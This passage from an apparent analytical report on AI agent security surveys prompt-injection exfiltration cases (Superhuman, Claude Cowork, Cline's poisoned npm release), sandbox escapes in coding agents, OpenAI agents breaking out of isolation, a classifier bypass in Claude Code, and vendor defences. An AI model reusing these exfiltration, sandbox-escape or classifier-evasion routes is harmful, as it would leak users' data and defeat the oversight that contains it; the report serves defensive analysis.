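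Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. When he published the details on 9 February, Cline's developers removed the agent within half an hour. They then tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but they deleted the wrong credential for npm, the service that distributes the command-line version. A management page showed no active credentials, so they believed they had finished. On 17 February somebody used the exposed npm credential, which still worked, to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000.

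The same article states that the attacker got in through an issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache. He considered the sorting agent the most obvious way in, however, without being sure that the attacker had used it.

If the attack took that path, several protections failed in turn: the model's resistance, the separation of permissions, the handling of Khan's report and the cancelling of credentials. The simplest change would have been to remove the agent's shell and its ability to write files. An injected title could then have caused a wrong label or a silly reply, but not a poisoned cache. Removing the cache from the release process would also have worked, even if an attacker fully controlled the agent.

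### Leaky permission lists

Restricting an agent to a list of approved websites or commands can fail if an entry allows more than the engineer intended. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a list of sites from which its pages could load images. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the list included docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect what others submit. A planted email made the assistant add an image whose address led to the attacker's form and included the text of other messages, so loading the image submitted that text. Willison says that dozens of emails could leak this way, including financial, legal and medical ones.

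In 2023, Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* described an attack that exploited the same mistake in Google's chatbot. The chatbot could load images only from Google's own addresses, but Google let the public run their own scripts at one of them, so an attacker could receive data there. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports that the Google Forms route also worked in OpenAI's Codex.

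Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Its list of approved domains included Anthropic's service for software developers. PromptArmor's researchers planted an instruction that contained an attacker's access key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. A list of domains cannot prevent this, because the user's account and the attacker's are on the same domain. Software outside the agent could have attached the user's own key to each request and rejected any other key.

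Data can also leak when an agent's email recipients are restricted. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its own user without approval. Willison reports that the mail program loaded outside images when the user opened these messages, so the image requests could leak links for downloading the user's files.

A command's name reveals little about what will run. Snowflake, a data company, released a coding agent that treated `cat`, a command for displaying files, as safe to run without approval. The shell allows one command to contain another, and the agent's checker did not look inside. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes how an attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that made the agent run the attacker's program. The researchers found the flaw two days after the product's release.

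The agent had a sandbox, but the faulty check also let commands run outside it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026) calls exploitation "non-deterministic and model-dependent", meaning the attack worked only when the model complied. Snowflake's users were therefore relying on the model to resist the attack, even though the product had an approval prompt and a sandbox.

These lists were all deterministic defences and still failed, so advocates of redesign cannot assume that fixed rules are safe just because no model applies them. Willison does not trust lists of approved command patterns. He would assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and would restrict the process with a sandbox that does not depend on the agent.

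A better rule for data would be based on who could receive it. Superhuman could have labelled each email with its permitted readers, as FIDES does, and treated loading an image as sending data. It would then have refused to put one person's mail into a URL that someone else could read, whichever company owned the domain. But an engineer would still have had to realise that loading an image can send data.

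### Trust beyond the sandbox

A sandbox can also fail while the agent stays within its limits, if a program outside the sandbox acts on what the agent has written. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) presents seven findings by Pillar Security about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The sandboxes around such agents usually let them write inside the project folder and protect everything else on the computer. This is not enough, because programs outside the sandbox may act on files in that folder.

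The project folder contains files that tell other programs what to do. In one finding, Cursor's agent changed a file belonging to the project's copy of Python. An extension in the same editor, running outside the sandbox, later ran that file to find out which versions of Python were installed. In other cases the file was a list of tasks for the editor to run or a setting for Git, the program that records changes to code. The agent had permission to write all of these files.

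Cohen and colleagues say that almost every escape worked by having something trusted act on what the agent wrote. By a strict count, that describes four of the seven. Another involved Docker, a background service with wide powers that three of the agents could contact directly. The remaining two resulted from faulty lists of what to forbid or allow. Antigravity's sandbox on Apple computers allowed everything it did not explicitly forbid, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults, and Codex approved `git show` by name, although some of the command's options do more than display information.

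The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products, while Google gave its two cases a lower priority, reasoning that an attacker would first have to deceive the user or persuade them to trust a malicious project. That makes an attack harder, but programmers often open strangers' projects, and the attack on Snowflake's agent began when a user asked it to review one. Because Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers between programs, the vendors' fixes are better evidence than its own description that the flaws were serious.

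Anthropic makes a similar assumption about project files by letting auto mode's edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and Cline's developers made one about their cache. Amp's settings and ChatGPT's memory, both in the table of eleven attacks, have the same weakness, because the agent could write something there that more trusted software would later rely on.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs that read the agent's files under the agent's own sandbox restrictions where possible, and requiring approval before an agent changes a file that can start other software. The first measure is comparable to site isolation in browsers. Either measure would have stopped the attack through Cursor's Python extension, though approval would have worked only if the person approving the change understood it.

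Information-flow control is harder to apply here because, to prevent these escapes, the labels in FIDES would have to stay attached to a file when it is written to disk and opened in other companies' programs, which don't support them. A full virtual machine for the project is easier to set up, but it helps only if the editor and its extensions also run inside it.

### Would a capable agent escape anyway?

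*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers a second objection to its proposals, that a sufficiently capable model will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation in internal tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The paper replies that the isolation was incomplete. It restricted the agents' direct connections, but the agents shared a service that could make outside requests for them and let them communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate. The paper concludes that OpenAI failed to mediate every request, and that the incident does not show that containment itself is ineffective.

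This diagnosis is plausible, but people could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any failure. A confined agent can cause a forbidden effect only if its request avoids the check, the check allows it, or the agent disables the check. The paper has a principle for each of these cases, so after any failure somebody can say that the engineers did not apply the principles fully. A supporter of classifiers could similarly say that any classifier an attacker had beaten needed more training.

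The reply is stronger if engineers say in advance what their design should prevent. A company could list everything an agent can write, every program that reads it and every service the agent can contact, and then state which effects should be impossible. If the agent later escaped, the list would help show whether the company had reasoned wrongly about a route it knew of or had not known where its own boundary was. Google's work on Android passed a test of this kind, because the claim that Rust prevents certain memory errors was specific enough for engineers to count the exceptions.

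The principles have some predictive value. Cline's cache, the project files in Pillar's findings and the shared service at OpenAI all connected a restricted process to a more powerful one. An engineer who studied one of these cases would have known what to look for in the others. She could also inspect the connections without waiting for an attack, which is one of the advantages the paper claims for written policies, though she could inspect only those she knew about.

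Companies with plenty of security expertise missed these flaws. If even they seldom achieve complete mediation around an ordinary computer with many services, the objection is largely right in practice, though the reply is right in principle. The paper accepts that such boundaries are hard to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

More capable models make each gap more dangerous. An outside attacker usually has to find a gap and then get the agent to use it. A capable agent trying to finish a task can find the gap itself, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it can retry and combine features in ways that a fixed policy doesn't cover. The most reliable response is to put the agent in a sandbox with access to few services and no valuable credentials. But an agent in such a sandbox can't freely install software or work across a company's systems,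 which many customers are paying for it to do.

### Missing denominators

A case report proves that an attack was possible on a particular product. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because it doesn't include the number of attempts. Even the Instagram figure of 20,225 is hard to interpret without knowing how many people asked the assistant for help and how many tried to abuse it. That total may also be too high. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound, since some of the people who reset their passwords may have owned the accounts.

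Most reports come from researchers who were looking for flaws. Johann Rehberger reported ten of the eleven attacks in the table, as well as the August 2026 bypass of auto mode, and the paper lists his website among its affiliations. The table may reflect his interests and skills as much as the dangers users face. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts attacks by four research teams in about ten days of July 2026. In one of them, any extension installed in the browser could fake a click and make Anthropic's browser agent read the user's mail. The agent's software checked that a click had occurred but not that a person had made it. This is a serious flaw, but the demonstration does not show whether criminals have used it.

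Public records also leave out many flaws that researchers find. The slides for *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat talk, list 26 reports of command-injection flaws in 16 coding agents. Only seven had received a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and only two of those entries had been published.

Case reports make layered defences look worse than they are, because usually nobody writes about it when a filter blocks a malicious email. The reports also can't show how many attacks the layers stopped before one got through. But a lack of reported attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe. In an essay that Willison discusses, Rehberger warns that organisations confuse the absence of a successful attack with strong security and gradually stop checking what their agents do.

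The reports also don't show whether another design would have stopped the attacks, because nobody has rebuilt these products and attacked them again. The answer is fairly certain where a single fixed check was missing, as with Meta's email addresses, but much less certain for an agent like Operator, whose job was to move between strangers' pages and the user's own accounts. CaMeL and FIDES have no comparable list of failures in public use, possibly only because hardly anyone has attacked them outside a laboratory.

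## What companies ship and how people use it

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell agents that combine fixed rules with models that judge individual actions. The products differ in which protections are on by default and who can make exceptions. Some restrictions of the kind advocates of redesign want are available, but customers often have to find the setting and turn it on.

### Lockdown Mode

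OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT targets one element of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. The company introduced it for enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), fixed rules disable features that an attacker could use to steal data. ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also can't download files or use agent mode or deep research.

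OpenAI's Lockdown Mode disables some ChatGPT features, and an attacker can't restore them by rewording a planted instruction. Such an instruction can still reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer, and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, doesn't promise that the setting makes data theft impossible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because its restrictions don't depend on a model that a devious attack could subvert.

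If the purchasing manager used a personal account, Lockdown Mode should stop her assistant from mailing the bids, though the assistant would also lose live access to her inbox. In a company workspace, the setting doesn't switch off every connected app. If the administrator has allowed the mail app to send, the white text could still cause the assistant to mail the bids. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an action that changes something unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't observe the effect.

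OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, which is meant for people such as executives and security teams. A personal user can turn it off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex. Willison infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined thief. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who thinks the protection is worth losing the features for people at elevated risk. But people may not know they are at elevated risk. The purchasing manager is neither an executive nor a security specialist, and she might not think of herself as a target until a rival wanted her bids.

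### Which sites Chrome's agent may touch

Google keeps more of the agent's abilities but restricts where it can use them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, assumes that the model planning the agent's steps is vulnerable because it reads web pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore approves or rejects each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's text, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly.

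Google took this idea partly from the dual-model design and CaMeL. CaMeL's interpreter applies written rules, while the critic judges whether an action serves the user's goal. The critic can get this wrong even when no one has hijacked it.

Chrome also limits the agent to websites that are relevant to the task. In the full design, the browser keeps two lists for each session, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a shopping cart, the recipe site could go on the first list and the shop on the second. Malicious text in the recipe then couldn't make the agent open the user's bank account, because the bank is on neither list. Chrome can also withhold embedded advertisements from the model if they come from unlisted sites.

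Code enforces the lists, but a model decides which sites belong on them. To protect that decision, Google keeps web content away from the model, as it does with the critic. Chrome also checks model-generated addresses against known public ones, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in a link. It asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites.

The first version was less strict than the full design. It tracked only the sites where the agent could act, and Parker said Google would adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction. Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker had said more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. Chrome can recognise a bank's site by checking its address against a list, but it may need a model to recognise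 other consequential actions.

Limits based on websites also do little when the attack and the secret are on the same site. If the manager reads her mail in a browser, the supplier's email, the rival bids in other messages and the send button may all be on her webmail site. The agent needs permission to act on that site to do its job, so the critic and the approval prompt would have to prevent the theft.

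Microsoft also combines classifiers with fixed rules, but the repeated flaws in Copilot show the weakness of blocking only the known ways data can leak.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex could change files only in the project folder and temporary folders by default, and the commands it ran had no network access. Some sensitive parts of the project, including Git's own files and Codex's settings, were read-only. Codex had to ask for approval before acting outside the sandbox. Customers could have a model review those requests instead of a person, but actions inside the sandbox needed no review.

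The sandbox boundary means users don't have to approve routine actions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that users trust enforced limits as well as the agent's intentions. These limits still let Codex read files almost anywhere on the computer, so keeping a password safe depends largely on network access staying off.

Building such a sandbox can be hard. In September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access, Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Windows had isolation tools, but one suited apps whose needs were known in advance, and another ran a disposable desktop separate from the programmer's real files and tools.

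Wiesen's first prototype discouraged network use by changing settings that well-behaved programs obey, but a malicious program could ignore them and open its own connection. The final version runs commands under a separate Windows account whose network access a firewall can block. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which Wiesen had tried to avoid requesting in the first prototype.

By contrast, current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions before they run. Anthropic also provides an operating-system sandbox, but it is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. It covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in file and web tools. If a customer turns the sandbox on but it can't start, commands run without it unless the customer has changed another setting.

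A model can loosen the restrictions of an active sandbox. In auto mode, Claude lists the network hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can request permission to run it outside, and the classifier reviews that request too. A strict setting disables this option to run commands outside the sandbox.

| Product | Fixed boundary | On by default | Who can make an exception |
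|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode | No live browsing, file downloads or agent mode | No | The user or an administrator |
| Chrome's agent | Acts only on sites accepted for the task | Yes | A model shielded from web content |
| Codex, June 2026 | Limited file changes and no network for commands | Yes | The user, or a reviewing model if chosen |
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Limited file changes and network hosts | No | A classifier in auto mode |

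A boundary with a model in the last column is safer than no boundary, because the attacker must first get an exception. But the guarantee is only as good as the decisions about exceptions. Other agents also leave sandboxing up to the user. Sophos notes that it is optional in OpenClaw, the agent the attacker installed through Cline.

### Anthropic's advice and its default

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends designing containment before steering the model's behaviour, to limit the damage an agent could do if everything else failed. Anthropic's chat service runs code in a temporary container on the company's own computers. Claude Cowork runs it in a virtual machine on the customer's computer, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands.

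An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why the company puts containment first. In February 2026, a tester emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the prompt, a defence that compares actions with the user's request would have found nothing suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have prevented the leak.

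Rehberger's August attack exploited a different gap. As Willison recounts, Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran Python code that loaded the standard `base64` module. That module needs another, `struct`, and Python instead ran a malicious file of the same name from the archive. Rehberger reported success in 80% of attempts. In a few attempts, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

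Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. It reportedly regards auto mode as a best-effort classifier and considers operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic to be the real boundary. Its documentation is consistent with that. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". A footnote in the containment article also describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

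The default setting does not follow this advice, since new customers get the classifier without the sandbox. Anthropic says customers must use isolation if they bypass permission checks completely, but treats it as an extra defence for unattended work in auto mode. This is defensible if the typical customer would otherwise approve everything, but it offers weak protection against an attacker like Rehberger, who was trying to get past the classifier.

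Isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Cowork's virtual machine originally contained the whole agent, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent out, so that only the code it executes runs in the virtual machine. Some companies' security software also couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic can export event logs, but these are not the same as live monitoring.

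### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three risky properties: untrustworthy input (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). Developers can use the rule to choose which ability to remove.

Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the open web and fills in forms. Because it reads untrusted input and can communicate externally, the developer runs its browser without the user's logins or private data. A coding agent inside a company might need to access and change production systems, so the developer filters its input by author. An agent's combination of properties can also change during a session. For example, it might research something online and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

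A diagram accompanying the rule labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which overstates their safety. An agent with A and C could follow a stranger's instruction to post spam or damage a public page, even without access to any secrets. Meta does not claim that the rule covers spam, an agent's own mistakes or false answers, and it warns that designs satisfying the rule can still fail.

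It can also be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Cline's issue-sorting agent appeared to lack property B because it had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with the release process, which gave it a path to B.

Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent that reads untrusted content and has access to private data also change data or communicate externally if a person approves. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, and a person confirms each booking. Evoke Security (2025), which sells security for AI agents, objects that this shifts the burden to the user. How well the rule works in such cases depends on how carefully people check what they approve.

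### How people answer prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The 1,053-person trial is better evidence of carelessness because its testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

The same users are more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to assess than a single command, and it comes before the user has spent hours on the session. Users may also reject a plan only because they want different work done, so the higher rejection rate doesn't measure vigilance about security.

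Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a program such as Python to run anything, which has practically the same effect. Auto mode sets aside these broad rules, so it restores a check that these users had removed.

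Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic takes this to mean that they watch for an agent going off track instead of examining each step. That may be a sensible way to catch a mistaken approach, but it is less useful against a theft that takes one command.

### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic compared real sessions only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

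Both figures are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, not of all sessions. For each mode, the share of all sessions that were both flagged and harmful is:

P(flagged and harmful) = P(flagged) × P(harmful | flagged)

Anthropic published the percentage of flagged sessions that were harmful in each mode, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, but not the percentage of sessions it flagged. Suppose it flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions and 72 of the 3,000 flagged auto-mode sessions would be harmful. Auto mode would have more known harm per session whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. If the flagging rates were equal, manual approval would have about 2.6 times as much known harm.

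The rates might differ. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A longer session contains more actions, any of which could trigger a flag. But Claude also gets more work done in a longer session, so a fair comparison might count harm per action or per finished task. Counting flagged sessions also leaves out any harm that the safety systems missed.

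There is also evidence that people choose the mode to suit the job. One engineer quoted by Vorwerck leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks every tool call himself. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the jobs where a serious accident is possible. Auto mode may still be safer, but the size of the gap in this comparison is a poor measure of how much harm the mode itself prevents.

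### Why riskier defaults remain

Vendors have a good reason not to restrict everyone as tightly as Lockdown Mode does. Many customers want agents because the agents can work unattended for hours. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that an agent had run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Engineers there disliked the constant approval requests so much that one had started building his own automatic reviewer.

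Anthropic says auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes. The teams that adopted it may already have differed from the others, and more proposals don't necessarily mean more finished software. Still, an agent is plainly less useful if it has to wait overnight for someone to approve an action.

A strict default could also backfire if it leads people to turn off all the protections. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to choose between tedious approvals and full access. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed. A classifier that people leave on may prevent more accidents than a sandbox they disable. This argument is weaker where the sandbox itself reduces interruptions, and Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

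OpenAI also argues that some users may reasonably accept the danger of certain network features, which it labels "Elevated Risk". That is fair when a programmer experiments with her own project. But the purchasing manager would be accepting a risk on behalf of suppliers whose confidential prices are in her files. She also can't learn from the label how likely a theft is, since OpenAI itself doesn't know what the next attack will look like.

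The companies in Vorwerck's article add their own controls to auto mode. Nuro's engineers forbid recursive deletion outright, a manager at Garner Health stops the agent from messaging people without approval, and Gusto sends many of its agents' tool calls through a separate checking service. These companies have specialist staff. Individual subscribers are less likely to add such rules, so the default matters more to them.

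### Normalisation of deviance

Rehberger has a less flattering explanation for permissive defaults, the "normalisation of deviance", a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. An organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the exception gradually becomes normal practice. Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger's essay on the concept in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights and kept flying.

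In Rehberger's version, companies let an unreliable model take consequential actions and then remove some of the human oversight because "it worked last time". But an agent that has read ten thousand honest emails without a problem could still obey the first malicious one.

Some of Anthropic's data fits this account. The share of users with their own approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also writes that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. It credits better safeguards and training, and says the downside of not using capable agents is growing.

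A company that relaxes a rule and gives agents more access because results on careful tests have improved is responding to evidence rather than normalising deviance. The large drop in attack success on recent models is such evidence, as long as the tests include attackers who adapt. In April 2026 Anthropic also judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for release, so success with earlier models had not led it to approve every further step automatically.

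Rehberger's argument applies best to decisions that rest on an absence of incidents. A company could avoid relying on that absence by stating in advance what result would make it withdraw a permission, and by continuing to test after customers have stopped complaining. In August, Willison recalled his prediction of a "challenger disaster" for coding-agent security in 2026 and said he would dearly like to be wrong. By Rehberger's reasoning, a year without such a disaster would not show that the defaults were safe.

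### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance supports both layered defences and restricted designs. NIST's 2022 handbook recommends both varied barriers and least privilege, but it covers systems in general and doesn't specify which tools an email assistant should have.

In a post specifically about language models for the British cyber agency, David C also asks developers both to make injections less likely and to limit what a successful one can do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, likewise recommends filtering and tight permissions for LLM applications.

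Newer work concerns the agent's identity. Anthropic refers readers to a NIST project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, and to joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, led by Australia's, on adopting agents. Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mixture of the two. With a separate identity, the manager's company could give the assistant fewer permissions than she has. The file server could also distinguish the assistant's requests from hers, but it still couldn't tell whether the assistant was following her instruction or the supplier's.

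CISA's Secure by Design campaign holds that security is the manufacturer's job, not the customer's. The agency developed this principle for ordinary software, but it also applies to agents, most directly to their default settings. Codex's sandbox fits the principle better than Claude Code's because it stays on unless the customer turns it off. Lockdown Mode has to be turned on, so it protects only people who already know they need it.
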